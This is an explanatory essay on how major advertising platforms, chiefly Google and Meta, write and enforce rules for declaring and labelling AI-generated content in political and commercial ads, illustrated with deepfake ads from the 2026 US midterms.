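# Advertising platform rules as a form of AI governance

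## Why advertising platforms can set rules for AI-made ads

Online advertising platforms sell ad space on search engines, social networks, video services and other websites. The two largest are Google, which also owns YouTube, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Each writes its own rules on what an ad may contain and checks ads against them, mostly with software. Since 2023, those rules have covered synthetic content, meaning images, video or audio generated or altered with AI or other digital tools. Some ads now require a declaration, in which the advertiser tells the platform that the ad contains synthetic content. Some carry an AI label, a notice to viewers that AI made or altered the ad.

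Legislatures have written laws on AI-made ads, but an advertiser usually encounters the platform's rule first, because the ad cannot run until the platform accepts it.

### From account to archive

To buy ads, an advertiser must open an account and supply a name and a means of payment. Those running election ads in some countries must also pass an identity check called advertiser verification, and Meta may ask other advertisers to do so if it notices signs of misrepresentation. A platform can refuse a customer at this stage. Its harshest sanction is suspending an account later, which stops all of the advertiser's ads.

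Advertisers accept a platform's standard terms when they open an account. Those terms include the platform's advertising policies, as updated over time, so the platform can add a rule on AI without asking advertisers to sign anything. Under Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*, the company may change its policies at any time without notice. Google's revised terms of July 2026 took effect without any action by advertisers, according to the trade-press report *Google Ads tells advertisers how their inputs will be used* (PPC Land, 2026).

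The advertiser then uploads the ad's text, images or video, chooses an audience, and provides the web page the ad links to. Increasingly, the platform's own software makes part of this material. PPC Land reports that Google's AI tools produced nearly 70 million pieces of ad material in the last quarter of 2025, and that nobody individually approves much of what viewers see. The advertiser also makes a declaration when uploading the ad.

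Ad review, in which a platform checks an ad against its rules, starts automatically. Google's *About the ad review process* lists the parts checked: headline, description, keywords, images, video and destination. Google finishes most reviews within one business day. An ad that passes becomes "Eligible", and one that breaks a policy becomes "Disapproved" and cannot run anywhere. Ads that may run only in some situations, such as gambling ads, become "Eligible (limited)". Meta reviews ads primarily with automated tools and typically finishes within 24 hours.

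An approved ad still has to win an auction. When someone opens a page or types a search, software compares the ads competing for the space based on what each advertiser will pay and the platform's estimate of the ad's quality and relevance. The platform can therefore limit an ad's reach without rejecting it. Meta warns that lower-quality ads may perform worse even if they break no rule.

Once an ad is on screen, the platform can label it, either on the ad itself or in its menu. In July 2026 Google added a panel called "How this ad was made" to the menu on ads in Search, YouTube and Discover (Sharma 2026, *Expanding AI transparency in ads*). Approval is also provisional. Under its *List of ad policies*, Google reviews an ad again if its systems flag the ad, its destination or the account behind it. The ad stops running during this review, and the advertiser cannot appeal until Google reaches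 a decision. Meta can also re-review and reject a live ad, and it lets users report ads they think break its policies.

The last step is the ad archive, a public database of ads that the platform has carried. Meta's Ad Library shows every ad now running. For ads about social issues, elections or politics, it also shows the spending range, who saw the ad and who was responsible for it, and Meta keeps those entries for seven years. Google's counterpart is the Ads Transparency Center. An archive lets people outside the company inspect ads, though it doesn't block any.

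### Where the power comes from

Platforms' power to set these rules comes most immediately from their contracts with advertisers. Google's US terms dated November 2021, since replaced, allowed it to reject or remove an ad "at any time for any or no reason" and to suspend an advertiser at any time. The changes Google announced for July 2026 concern arbitration, fees and advertisers' inputs to its AI tools, and the announcement mentions no change to the right to refuse ads. Meta may reject any ad at its sole discretion, including one that runs against its "competitive position, interests, or advertising philosophy". Terms this broad allow a platform to refuse an ad because it uses an undeclared AI-made voice.

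The contract also assigns responsibility for the ad. Google's 2021 terms made the advertiser solely responsible, even for material from Google's optional tools, and required the advertiser to cover Google's costs if a third party sued over the ad. The 2026 notice reinforces the advertiser's duty to review, approve or remove whatever those tools generate.

These terms vary by country. In Australia, Google may reject an ad only when "acting reasonably" and on listed grounds, such as a suspected policy breach, a legal requirement or possible harm to a user. One of the grounds is protecting Google's own legitimate interests, which gives it considerable discretion, but an Australian advertiser can still argue that a rejection was unreasonable. Sometimes the platform is passing on a government's rule, as when Google tells advertisers in Taiwan that local law requires them to disclose the use of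 deepfake technology or AI to generate a person's image.

Contracts give platforms power over their customers, but in the United States the main obstacle to a government ordering platforms to carry certain ads is the First Amendment, which restrains government and generally does not bind private companies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reads it as strongly protecting a company's right to curate its own platform. The Supreme Court moved some way toward this view in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), reasoning that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts in its main feed. The decision supports a right to refuse ads mostly by analogy, because the justices were discussing feeds rather than ad sales and sent the cases back to the lower courts.

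Section 230, a US law of 1996, shields online services from most liability for content that others supply. *The New Governors* (Klonick, 2018) traces it to two defamation cases about early online forums. CompuServe escaped liability partly because it did not review what people posted, while Prodigy faced liability because it did moderate. Together, the decisions made it legally safer not to review content at all. Section 230 changed that, so a platform can now screen ads for deepfakes (realistic synthetic content showing a real person saying or doing what they did not say or do) without becoming liable as publisher for those it misses. Platforms could already refuse ads, but the law reduced the legal risk of screening them. Section 230 does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims. It also does not protect a company for content that the company helped to create, which makes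 ads from a platform's own AI tools a harder case.

US broadcasters have much less freedom than online platforms to reject candidates' ads. The Communications Act requires commercial stations to give candidates for federal office reasonable access to airtime and bars them from censoring an ad in which a candidate appears. Because stations can't censor these ads, the Supreme Court held in 1959 that they are not liable for defamation in what the candidate says. So if a Senate candidate appears in an ad that also contains a deepfake of an opponent, a television station generally has to air it as delivered, while Google and Meta can reject it, label it or close the advertiser's account. The broadcast rule protects only candidates, so stations can and do reject ads from outside groups.

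In 2019 Facebook removed ads from Senator Elizabeth Warren's presidential campaign that called for breaking up the company, on the ground that they misused its logo. A broadcaster generally could not have removed them. Facebook restored the ads after an outcry. McGregor and Kreiss, in *Conservatives say Google and Facebook are censoring them. Here's the real background*, cite the episode as a sign of unclear and inconsistent standards.

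Platforms under the same US law have used their discretion in very different ways. *Political Advertising, Digital Platforms, and the Deficiences of Self-Regulation* (Yablon, 2020) surveys their policies before the 2020 election, none of which was required by statute. Twitter, now X, had banned political ads (a later owner lifted the ban). Facebook accepted them and exempted politicians from fact-checking. Google also accepted them but restricted verifiably false claims and narrow targeting of voters. TikTok thought political ads unsuited to the mood of its app, and Spotify suspended them because it lacked the systems to vet them properly.

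A small website has the same legal freedom as Google to reject an ad, but its policy would hardly count as governance because advertisers can easily go elsewhere. In 2018 Google and Facebook together held 58% of a $111 billion digital advertising market. Kreiss and McGregor (2019) cite this figure in *The "Arbiters of What Our Voters See"* to explain why political campaigns depend on the two companies. The share has surely changed since, but that dependence turns a company's rules into conditions for reaching the public.

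### How a platform learns that an ad is AI-made

A platform has to identify AI-made ads to apply a rule to them. It can ask the advertiser, read the file's metadata, look for a hidden watermark, or estimate from the content whether AI made it.

Platforms can ask advertisers to declare whether an ad contains AI-made content, and Google does this in two ways. Election advertisers tick a checkbox headed "Altered or synthetic content", which Google's *Update to our policy on Disclosure requirements for synthetic content (July 2024)* (2024) introduced into campaign settings. Since July 2026, Google has also had a general AI label setting across its advertising products, but its *Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)* (2026) tells election advertisers to keep using their own checkbox. *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026) describes the general setting for agencies that buy through Google's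 programming interfaces as a field that takes the value synthetic or not synthetic, which nobody can return to blank once they have filled it in. A declaration can capture things that no software could infer, such as whether an event in a video really happened. Its weakness is that advertisers with something to hide have little reason to tick the box.

Provenance metadata is signed information inside a file about how it was made. The usual format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and Google. A camera, editing program or image generator records what it did and signs the record cryptographically, so that software can later confirm who signed it and whether the file has changed since. The record can show that a trained model produced the image. The metadata is good evidence when present, but anyone can remove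 it, and a screenshot doesn't include it. The use of an AI tool also doesn't prove that a picture misleads. In 2024, according to Rijo, Meta applied its "Made with AI" label to genuine photographs that people had merely retouched with AI tools, and after complaints it changed the wording to "AI info".

A watermark here is an invisible mark in the content itself that software can read. Google's watermarking system, SynthID, changes an image's pixel values too slightly for a person to notice, and a matching detector finds the pattern. Because the mark is part of the image, it can survive some cropping and compression that would destroy metadata. Google embeds such marks in the output of its generative AI tools, and when an advertiser uses Google's own ad tools, the company automatically adds the disclosure to the ad's menu. A SynthID detector finds only SynthID marks, so it will not identify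 an AI-made ad from a generator that doesn't add them.

A classifier is a model that estimates whether an ad or file belongs to a category, such as political or AI-made. Developers train it on examples from inside and outside the category, and it returns a score for each new ad. It needs no cooperation from the advertiser or the maker of the AI tool, so it is the only one of these methods that could catch someone determined to avoid detection. Because the score is an estimate, the platform has to choose a threshold for acting on it. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives (violating ads missed) but increases false positives (permitted ads wrongly flagged).

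### When private rules amount to governance

Legal scholars and political scientists were describing platforms as regulators before generative AI reached advertising. Klonick studied how Facebook, Twitter and YouTube moderated users' posts and found that their systems resembled a legal system, with detailed rules, people trained to apply them and regular revisions under outside pressure. Klonick calls platforms "New Governors" that stand between the state and people who speak or publish, and identifies their weakness as having little direct accountability to users. Yablon goes further in criticizing the rules for political ads, arguing that companies defend them in the language of democracy but adopt them by "corporate fiat".

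Gorwa (2019), in *What is platform governance?*, broadens the analysis to include the relationships among platforms, users, advertisers and governments. This view seems to suit advertising better, since a statute, a company policy and an industry standard may all shape a single label.

Kreiss and McGregor studied advertising directly, interviewing former Google and Facebook employees and political practitioners and reading 45 emails between Facebook staff and two campaigns. They chose political ads as a case where clear rules should be easiest to find, because each ad is a commercial transaction that the company must approve in advance. They found that decisions were opaque and sometimes negotiated between campaign staff and company employees, and that campaigns had few ways to contest them. Their evidence stops in early 2018, and both companies have since published far more, but the study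 is still a useful warning against judging a system by its written policy.

De facto governance means control over what people do in practice by someone the law has not appointed to exercise it. For AI-made ads, the evidence would be that advertisers declare, change or drop ads because of a platform's rule. Neither the power to refuse ads nor a published policy is enough. Six questions help to tell whether a rule changes what advertisers do. Detection and punishment probably matter most, because a rule that fails on those governs only the advertisers who were willing to follow it anyway.

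1. Is there a clear rule? An advertiser should be able to tell before buying whether a particular ad needs a declaration.
2. Whom does it reach? A duty on election advertisers leaves out a company selling diet pills with an invented doctor, and a rule on one platform does not follow the ad to another.
3. Are breaches detected? The number of ads a platform removes means little without some estimate of the number it missed.
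4. Are breaches punished? Rejection costs little if the advertiser can upload a slightly different version the same afternoon. Losing the account costs more, at least for an advertiser who cannot easily open a new one.
5. Can decisions be challenged? This concerns the advertiser whose ad the platform refused, and also the person whose face appears in a deepfake that the platform let through.
6. Can outsiders check? Researchers, journalists and regulators need to be able to see which ads ran, who paid for them and whether they carried a label.

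## Which political ads must be declared as AI-made

Google and Meta both require some political advertisers to declare synthetic content, but their rules cover different ads, so a campaign may have to declare an ad on one platform but not the other. Neither rule forbids synthetic content, so a campaign can run a fabricated scene of its opponent on YouTube or Facebook if it declares the scene and breaks no other policy.

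### Google's test

Google's *Political content* policy requires a declaration for an election ad if it contains synthetic content that shows people or events inauthentically and that content matters to the ad's claims. The requirement covers only ads that run under the rules of a country where Google verifies election advertisers.

Google defines "election ad" separately for each country. In the United States, under its *Update to Political Content policy (July 2024)* (2024), the term covers any ad that features a federal, state or territorial officeholder or candidate, a political party, or a state or territorial ballot measure. An ad in a governor's race therefore counts. The definition depends on who or what appears in the ad, regardless of who pays for it. It generally excludes ads about mayoral races, as well as ads about issues such as abortion or immigration that feature no politician,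 party or ballot measure.

Google's declaration rule for election ads covers Argentina, Australia, Chile, India, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Google's *Updates to Political content policy (September 2023)* (2023), which announced the rule, limited it to places where Google required election advertisers to be verified. The current version has much the same effect, because Google defines election ads only for the listed countries. Google refuses most election ads in some other places, including the European Union, Brazil, South Korea and Taiwan. Nigeria is in neither group, so an advertiser there could run a deepfake of a candidate without making an election declaration, though Google's other policies would still apply.

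Google's rule covers images, video and audio but not text, so a campaign doesn't have to declare that a chatbot wrote its script if a human announcer reads it. The rule applies to anything "synthetic or digitally altered", whether or not AI was used. An ad therefore also needs a declaration if an editor uses ordinary software to join a candidate's answers to two different questions so that the candidate seems to say something new.

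The content must also "inauthentically depict real or realistic-looking people or events". Google's two examples are content that makes a person appear to say or do something they didn't, and content that alters footage of a real event or realistically portrays scenes that never took place. Read literally, the rule would cover a digital cartoon of a real senator, because the person depicted only has to be real or realistic-looking. Google probably doesn't intend this, since a cartoon doesn't make it appear that the senator really did anything, but advertisers have to infer that from the examples.

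Finally, Google exempts alterations that are "inconsequential to the claims made in the ad". It lists resizing, cropping, color correction, red-eye removal, and background edits that do not create realistic depictions of actual events. These are all minor technical changes, but the test is about claims, so a campaign could read it more broadly. Suppose a candidate promises to hire more nurses while the ad shows an AI-generated hospital ward. The promise doesn't depend on the ward, so the campaign could reasonably treat the image as exempt. If the narrator instead says that the governor let the local hospital fall apart, the same ward with peeling walls starts to look like evidence, and the campaign should declare it.

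### Meta's test

Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* applies to a wider range of ads than Google's definition. It covers ads by, for or about a candidate, political figure, party or political action committee, ads about any election or referendum, and ads about a social issue in the place where they run. This includes the mayoral ad and the abortion ad that Google's definition excludes. Meta doesn't list the countries where the AI rule applies, but says the declaration feature may not be available everywhere.

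Within that category, an advertiser must declare a photorealistic image or video, or realistic-sounding audio, that someone created or edited with "third-party generative AI tools" to do any of the following:

- depict a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do;
- depict an invented person who looks real, or an event that looks real but never took place, or change footage of a real event;
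- depict a realistic event that allegedly occurred, using something other than a true image, video or recording of it.

The last item in Meta's list covers re-creations. If a campaign believes that a governor met donors in a private room and generates a video of the meeting, it must declare the video even if the meeting took place. Google's examples don't address this case directly. A generated video of a real meeting is probably still an inauthentic depiction under Google's rule, but a campaign might argue otherwise because the examples mention scenes that "did not actually take place". Meta's wording rules out that argument.

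Meta's rule used to cover more than AI. When it came into effect in January 2024, Social Media Today reported that it applied to content digitally created or altered "by AI or other methods". Meta later replaced this with the reference to third-party generative AI tools, in the same revision that announced automatic detection from June 2026. An editor who joins two answers with ordinary software therefore no longer has to declare this to Meta, and neither does a campaign that hires a human impressionist to imitate an opponent's voice. This is a real gap, because deceptive editing is much older than generative AI and often cheaper.

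The term "third-party" also excludes Meta's own tools. That matters less, because Meta knows when an advertiser has used them. Meta (2025) says it puts an "AI info" label on ads that its generative tools created or significantly edited. Advertisers don't have to report using these tools.

Unlike Google's rule, Meta's current text has no exemption for inconsequential content. When Meta announced the rule, Fortune (2023) reported that modest uses of AI, such as resizing or sharpening an image, would need no disclosure. That would still be true, since those edits don't produce any of the listed depictions. But the AI-generated hospital ward would need a declaration if it contained photorealistic nurses, even if they didn't matter to the candidate's promise, because they are realistic-looking people who do not exist. Meta's rule thus applies to a narrower range of tools than Google's but covers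 more harmless scenery.

### From the checkbox to the label

On Google, the advertiser ticks the "Altered or synthetic content" box in its campaign settings. A campaign here is a group of ads that share a budget and settings, so one tick apparently covers every ad in the group, including any without synthetic content.

Who writes the label depends on where the ad appears. Google generates it for mobile phone ads in feeds and in Shorts (YouTube's short vertical videos), and for in-stream ads, which play before or during a video, on computers, phones and television screens. In every other format, the advertiser must tick the box and also put a "clear and conspicuous" notice in the ad, where viewers are likely to see it. Google's sample wordings include "This audio was computer generated" and "This image does not depict real events".

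Google adds the in-stream label when it shows the ad, so the label isn't part of the video file. The same file shown on television or in a news report carries no notice unless the campaign put one there. A reporter who finds no AI notice in a video therefore can't conclude that the campaign failed to tick Google's box.

When an advertiser declares that it used AI, Meta (2026) promises to add information to the ad and to its Ad Library, which held more than 18 million US entries on political and social issues in February 2026. Researchers can later check there which campaigns declared AI use. Google's policy includes no similar commitment for its Ads Transparency Center.

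Since June 2026, Meta has also looked for third-party AI content itself. When it finds some, it adds an "AI info" label to the "About this ad" panel, where fewer people will see it because they have to open the three-dot menu. Social Media Today quotes Meta as saying that it uses industry-standard methods such as C2PA metadata. Advertisers can strip out this metadata, so detection can miss AI content. Meta says in its policy that "no advertiser action is required" for this detection, but its June notice states that political advertisers must still declare AI content in the cases the rule covers.

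The stated penalties are mild. Meta rejects an ad if it determines that the advertiser failed to make the required declaration, and repeated failures "may result in penalties" that Meta doesn't specify. Google promises at least seven days' warning before it suspends an account, so an advertiser that first breaks the rule in the last week of October has little reason to fear losing its account before a November vote. Google can disapprove the ad before suspending the account, and it reserves the right to disclose information about the account and its political ads to the public or to regulators.

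### Meta's block in the last week

In February 2026, Meta said it would block new ads about politics, elections and social issues during the final week before the November US midterms, as it had in earlier election cycles. It explained that there may not be enough time to contest new claims. The block covers every new ad in those categories, whether or not it uses AI.

An ad may keep running if it appeared on someone's screen at least once before the block began. A campaign can therefore show a fabricated scene briefly eight days before the vote and spend most of its money on it in the final week. Because of the block, though, the ad must already be in the Ad Library by then, so opponents and reporters who watch the archive have some time to respond. The block doesn't apply to ordinary unpaid posts.

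For the 2024 election, Google's *Update to Political Content policy* (2024) announced a pause on ads relating to US elections, starting after the last polls closed. The pause can limit false claims about who won, but it would not stop a deepfake that appears the weekend before the election.

### TikTok and X

TikTok's *Politics, Governments, and Elections*, updated in October 2025, bans political ads, so the question of declaring AI in them is mostly irrelevant on that platform. The ban covers any paid content that refers to, promotes or opposes a current official, a candidate, a party or a political action committee, and any advocacy about elections, ballot measures or government policy. It also covers merchandise with campaign slogans and payments to creators for political posts. Politicians, parties and political action committees can't advertise on TikTok, even on nonpolitical subjects.

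The exceptions are narrow. Government bodies may advertise tourism, public health or jobs if they work through a TikTok sales representative and are certified. Only election authorities may advertise about elections, and only on matters such as how to register and vote.

TikTok's ban on political ads applies only to paid promotion, so a campaign can still post an AI-made video of its opponent as an ordinary video, subject to TikTok's general rules for users.

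X accepts political ads in a list of countries that includes the United States, and its *Political Content* policy does not require advertisers to declare the use of AI. Advertisers must be certified before running campaigning ads, which include any ad from a super PAC, and only a country's own citizens or organizations may buy campaigning ads aimed at it. X bars "false or misleading content" from political ads, but its three examples all concern voting: false information on how to take part, information meant to intimidate people out of taking part, and information meant to undermine confidence in an election. X could decide that a deepfake of a candidate is misleading, but advertisers can't tell from the policy whether it will. For a breach, X's *Political Ad Advertising Terms and Conditions* let it revoke the advertiser's certification, stop the ad or suspend the account.

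X also makes advertisers solely responsible for complying with disclosure laws. In a state with no law on AI in political ads, advertisers therefore have no specific duty to declare AI use on X. Snap, Reddit and Microsoft have their own ad policies, and declaring AI use to Google or Meta doesn't satisfy any of them.

### Three ads from the 2026 midterms

The two tests are easier to judge on real ads. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, collects AI-made ads from the 2026 US midterm campaigns. The three below range from a clear case to a doubtful one. Campaigns also used such ads on television and in unpaid posts, where these rules don't apply, so the question for each is what the advertiser would have to declare if it bought space for the ad from Google or Meta.

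Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums) aligned with Senate Republicans, ran a series of deepfakes of Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia. The group mocked his campaign's reported spending on hair and makeup by showing him having beauty treatments, and said that he has "a lot to cover up".

Both Google's and Meta's policies seem clearly to require a declaration for these ads. Under Google's policy, they are election ads because they feature a sitting senator, and they make a real person appear to do something he did not do. Under Meta's, they are ads about a political figure that show a real person in scenes that never happened, and they would be exempt only if the advertiser had used Meta's own tools.

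Google's rule exempts inconsequential edits such as color correction, and the super PAC's best argument would be that its scenes qualify because they only illustrate a claim about spending. That claim has some truth in it. Torpy (2026), in *Ossoff makeup ads hint of Collins' flagging foundation*, reports that campaign records show payments of $2,887 to a makeup artist this year. The argument is still weak under Google's rule, because the invented scenes show the behavior that the ads ridicule. It fails under Meta's rule, which has no such exemption and also covers realistic depictions of events that allegedly occurred.

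Torpy also describes a Republican super PAC's ad on the same theme, in which an actor sitting on a forklift winces at the senator's use of makeup. If a camera filmed the actor, neither platform requires a declaration. The two ads make nearly the same accusation, but only the one with fabricated footage of Ossoff falls under the rules, which apply regardless of whether an attack is fair.

Solender found that the deepfake ads do not disclose their use of AI, that Georgia law doesn't require them to, and that no federal law specifically regulates AI-made political ads. A platform's rule may therefore have been the only rule requiring the super PAC to disclose this. Senator Ossoff said that the ad "should come down immediately", but both rules allow a declared deepfake to stay up.

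Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, released an ad in which an AI version of Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor, talks about taxes, abortion and data centers. The fake Shapiro says the ad "was created with AI, thanks to big, beautiful data centers". He then says he fast-tracked data centers after the industry gave him $5 million in political contributions.

The ad must be declared under Google's rules. Google's definition of an election ad covers governors, and the ad makes Shapiro appear to say things he did not say. The invented words contain the ad's main accusation, so they are not inconsequential. Meta also requires a declaration if the figure is photorealistic or the voice sounds real, so a convincing clone of Shapiro's voice would be enough even if the campaign had drawn him as a cartoon.

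An ad's own admission that it was made with AI does not count as the declaration for Meta, because the advertiser has to tell Meta, which then adds the label. Google also requires the advertiser to tick a box in every case. The admission could matter only in formats where Google leaves the notice to the advertiser, and there it might fall short. Someone watching without sound could miss it, and someone who hears the fake governor say it might take it for part of the joke. In Michigan, a super PAC called Front Line Action made the admission more plainly in an ad against the Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed, which tells viewers in writing and aloud that AI made some or all of it.

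Garrity's ad is obviously a parody, but neither Google's policy nor Meta's exempts satire. There is a reasonable case for an exemption, since a label on an obvious joke tells viewers what they already know and may spoil it. But almost any attack ad with a comic premise could claim the exemption, including the Ossoff ads and a Texas ad by Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in which an AI version of the Democrat James Talarico defaces a Bible with crayon. Reviewers would then have to decide which ads viewers might believe. Because the rules require only a label, covering satire burdens campaigns much less than it would under a ban.

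Satire can still indirectly affect whether an ad must be declared, by making the ad less realistic. For example, Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, released an AI-generated ad in which the Tooth Fairy struggles to find cash for children and says she "just can't afford to be the Tooth Fairy in Kathy Hochul's New York".

The fairy ad is a political ad for Meta because a candidate's campaign made it. It is almost certainly an election ad for Google too, because it names the sitting governor, although Google doesn't define what it means to "feature" an officeholder. No real person says or does anything false in the ad, so whether it needs a declaration depends first on how the fairy looks. If she is a cartoon, neither rule applies. If she looks like an actual woman wearing wings, she is arguably a "realistic-looking person that does not exist", which Meta requires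 advertisers to declare even if no adult would believe in her. But Meta's wording leaves room to argue that a fairy is not a realistic-looking person, however realistically she is drawn.

Google's exemption for inconsequential AI content gives the campaign a second reason not to declare the ad. The ad claims that New York has become too expensive, and believing the Tooth Fairy was real wouldn't make anyone more likely to accept that, so the fairy is inconsequential in the ordinary sense of the word. However, Google's examples go no further than cropping and background edits, while AI made this entire ad. The exemption should probably cover it, but an advertiser couldn't be sure before buying.

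If the ad showed a photorealistic Hochul taking a coin from under a child's pillow, both platforms would clearly require a declaration, however silly the scene. Another Blakeman ad comes close to this. In it, the campaign says on screen that it asked AI for "a truthful Kathy Hochul ad", then shows invented scenes of Hochul at an upscale dinner and outside a police precinct, so the ad needs a declaration on both platforms.

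A harder case is a Kentucky ad by No Going Back PAC, which included several deepfakes of the congressional candidate Zach Dembo. In one scene Dembo only stares into the camera. Meta's rule seems to cover this scene, since the real Dembo did not do that on that occasion. Under Google's rule, the PAC could argue that it claimed nothing by showing him stare. Dembo objected that the ad lied about his appearance, which suggests that this argument is open to dispute, because an unflattering face can be part of the attack even when the script never mentions it.

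A campaign that is unsure whether it must declare an ad can declare it anyway. Google and Meta will then label the ad, whereas they may reject it mid-campaign if it needed a declaration and didn't have one. Some campaigns will still take that risk, particularly if they think the label would weaken the ad or that nobody will check.

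## How AI is labelled in commercial ads

Neither Google nor Meta requires advertisers to declare every commercial ad that contains AI-made material. Each company has set its own rule on when advertisers must declare AI use in political ads. For commercial ads, Google mostly follows local law, and Meta adds labels itself when it finds evidence of AI.

Suppose a mattress company uses AI to generate a photograph of a woman waking up rested. She is a synthetic performer, meaning a realistic AI-made person in an ad who is not any identifiable real person. Meta would require a political candidate to declare the same picture, because its political rule covers realistic-looking people who do not exist, but it doesn't require this of the mattress company. As a law firm explains in Advertising Law Updates' *Google Adds AI Transparency Features for Ad Placements*, Google doesn't require a label on every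 AI-made ad, but its policies follow the rules of the places where an ad runs if those places require one.

General rules against deception apply no matter how an advertiser makes an ad. Sharma writes that Google prohibits misleading and deceptive ads "whether created with AI or not". If an AI-generated woman says that a mattress cured her back pain, when it has cured nobody's, the ad is as deceptive as it would be with a paid actor, and an AI label wouldn't change that.

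One likely reason for the lighter approach is that commercial advertisers use AI for a huge number of small jobs. Google's *AI Transparency in ads* separates cropping and standard editing from tools that generate content resembling real people, places or events. A duty to declare every use would require a label even on a shoe photo with a tidied background.

In February 2024, Google began requiring a metadata tag on AI-generated images in Merchant Center, where retailers upload their product listings. Software can read the tag, but shoppers don't see it. In PPC Land's view, Google's newer label setting has largely replaced the tag.

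### Google's label setting

Google announced the AI label setting on July 9, 2026 for Google Ads, Merchant Center, the desktop program Ads Editor, and two products used by large advertisers and agencies, Display & Video 360 and Campaign Manager 360. The advertiser marks individual images and videos, whereas the election checkbox covers a whole campaign. PPC Land describes a "Review assets" prompt that appears when ads in a new campaign may need a label. The advertiser then chooses between "Label this asset as created or edited with AI" and "Don't label this asset".

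The setting only requires commercial advertisers to consider whether someone used AI, while the election rule requires advertisers to consider whether an image misrepresents people or events, whatever technique was used. If an editor pastes an athlete into a sneaker ad by hand, the advertiser has nothing to mark, but would have to declare the same kind of edit if it involved a candidate in an election ad.

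When an image is marked, Google adds a disclosure to the "How this ad was made" panel in the ad's menu, everywhere in the world. In the European Union, India and New York, whose laws require disclosure in some AI-made ads, Google also puts a visible notice on the ad itself. Google tells developers that it applies these notices when it serves the ad. A shopper in Buffalo could therefore see a notice on the mattress ad, while a shopper in Cleveland would have to open the menu to find the disclosure.

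Google's "How this ad was made" entry appears only on ads that use AI-made or AI-edited material. If an ad lacks the entry, viewers can't tell whether it was made without AI or Google wasn't told that AI was used. The Next Web's *Google will now tell you which ads were made with AI* describes disclosure for ads built outside Google's own tools as "on the honour system".

An advertiser can also leave the setting blank, at least in Display & Video 360's programming interface, where Google calls the field optional and applies no label if it is left blank. This gives advertisers an easy way to avoid a label on an AI-made image without falsely declaring it "not synthetic". Loves Data's *What are AI labels in Google Ads?* predicts that smaller advertisers will often skip the setting, particularly when they can't tell what requires disclosure.

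Even an honest advertiser can find it hard to answer, because Google explains "not synthetic" in two ways on the same page. One explanation is that the content doesn't require a label, and the other is that the advertiser attests that the content was "not created or edited with AI". If the mattress company used AI only to smooth a wrinkled sheet, and local law exempted such a small edit, "not synthetic" would be true in the first sense but false in the second.

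Google sometimes applies a label without waiting for the advertiser. PPC Land lists three cases from Google's documentation:

- local law requires Google itself to label the ad;
- Google receives signals from other platforms that the ad involves AI;
- the advertiser uses one of Google's fully automated tools to generate and serve the ad.

Advertisers can't remove a label that Google applies in these cases. The signals from other platforms, which presumably include metadata from outside image generators, could matter most in practice. If Google reads this metadata widely, the system will depend less on advertisers' honesty.

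Google's own tools are a partial exception to the honor system. When an advertiser uses them, Google always adds the disclosure to the panel, but it promises automatic labels for only "some" of these ads. Google asks advertisers whether to label images generated in Ads Editor, so it apparently leaves the visible notice to them even when it can know that AI made the image.

Some advertisers will prefer to write their own notice. Google normally restricts text overlays and watermarks on ad images, so it has said that AI labels don't break those policies. It also warns advertisers to keep labels out of the outer 5.5% of the image, because its systems may trim the edges. Its automatic image enhancements can also crop out a label entirely, even one that complies with the law.

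The label also doesn't carry over with the image, so an advertiser that labels a picture in Google Ads has to label it again after uploading it to Display & Video 360. YouTube separately requires people who upload realistic synthetic content to disclose it. According to AdExchanger, YouTube may add the disclosure later if the uploader leaves it out.

Google states that using the setting doesn't guarantee compliance with any regulation, and advises advertisers to seek legal guidance. According to Google's *AI labeling regulations* (2026), the company gives no labeling tools to websites that carry its ads. PPC Land concludes that all legal responsibility rests with the advertiser. Google probably intends this, but its help page doesn't determine whom a regulator may pursue. Rijo cites a guide from the trade body IAB Austria, which finds that under EU law the duty usually falls on the advertiser's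 agency.

### Meta's labels

Meta began labeling commercial ads in 2024 with those that advertisers made using its own generative tools. In February 2025 Meta set out when a label would appear:

- If the tools made no significant edit and added no photorealistic person, the ad got no label.
- If they made a significant edit, the label went either in the three-dot menu or next to the word "Sponsored" at the top of the ad.
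- If they added a photorealistic person, the label had to go next to "Sponsored", where viewers could see it without opening anything.

The mattress company's ad would therefore have carried a visible notice if the company had generated the woman with Meta's tools, but not if it had used another company's generator.

In June 2026, when Meta began detecting third-party AI in ads, it also moved the labels for its own AI tools into the "About this ad" menu. More ads now qualify for a label, but fewer display it openly. Social Media Today's *Meta adds updated disclosure tags for AI-generated ads* (2026) reports that Meta's tools for generating backgrounds, generating whole images and animating still pictures can all trigger the same "AI info" label, so viewers can't tell from it whether AI generated the person in an ad or only the background.

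It is unclear how much of Meta's rule on photorealistic people still applies. On its US help page in August 2026, Meta said the label appears in "About this ad" and "sometimes" also next to "Sponsored". It didn't say when, and it no longer mentioned photorealistic people. On its UK help page in July 2026, Meta still promised a label next to "Sponsored" for an AI-generated photorealistic person. It also told UK readers that ads made with third-party tools would carry no label, the opposite of what it told US readers.

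The UK page was probably out of date, because it still described the declaration rule for political ads as covering any digitally created or altered content, wording Meta dropped when it announced automatic detection. The rules may instead differ by region, since Meta warns that the experience may vary "due to legal requirements". In the United States, at least, Meta no longer promises that an ad with a photorealistic AI-made person will carry a visible label. Meta is also replacing "Sponsored" on Instagram with a smaller "Ad" tag, which users may find harder to notice, according to Social Media Today.

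Meta relies on C2PA metadata to identify images made with third-party AI tools, so an advertiser's picture could go unlabeled if the tool doesn't write any. Google asks commercial advertisers about AI, but Meta describes a duty to declare it only for political ads. Meta's system therefore detects AI use when an advertiser leaves the metadata in place and misses it when an advertiser removes the metadata, whether or not either meant to hide anything.

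Labels based on metadata can also overstate what AI did, as Meta's "Made with AI" label did in 2024. Meta explains in its guidance on unpaid posts that photo editors that use AI to change an image's size or color may leave a signal that Meta's systems use to decide on a label. Meta says that ads with such minor changes won't carry the "AI info" label. To keep that promise for ads edited with outside tools, it needs metadata detailed enough to distinguish a color correction from an AI-generated person.

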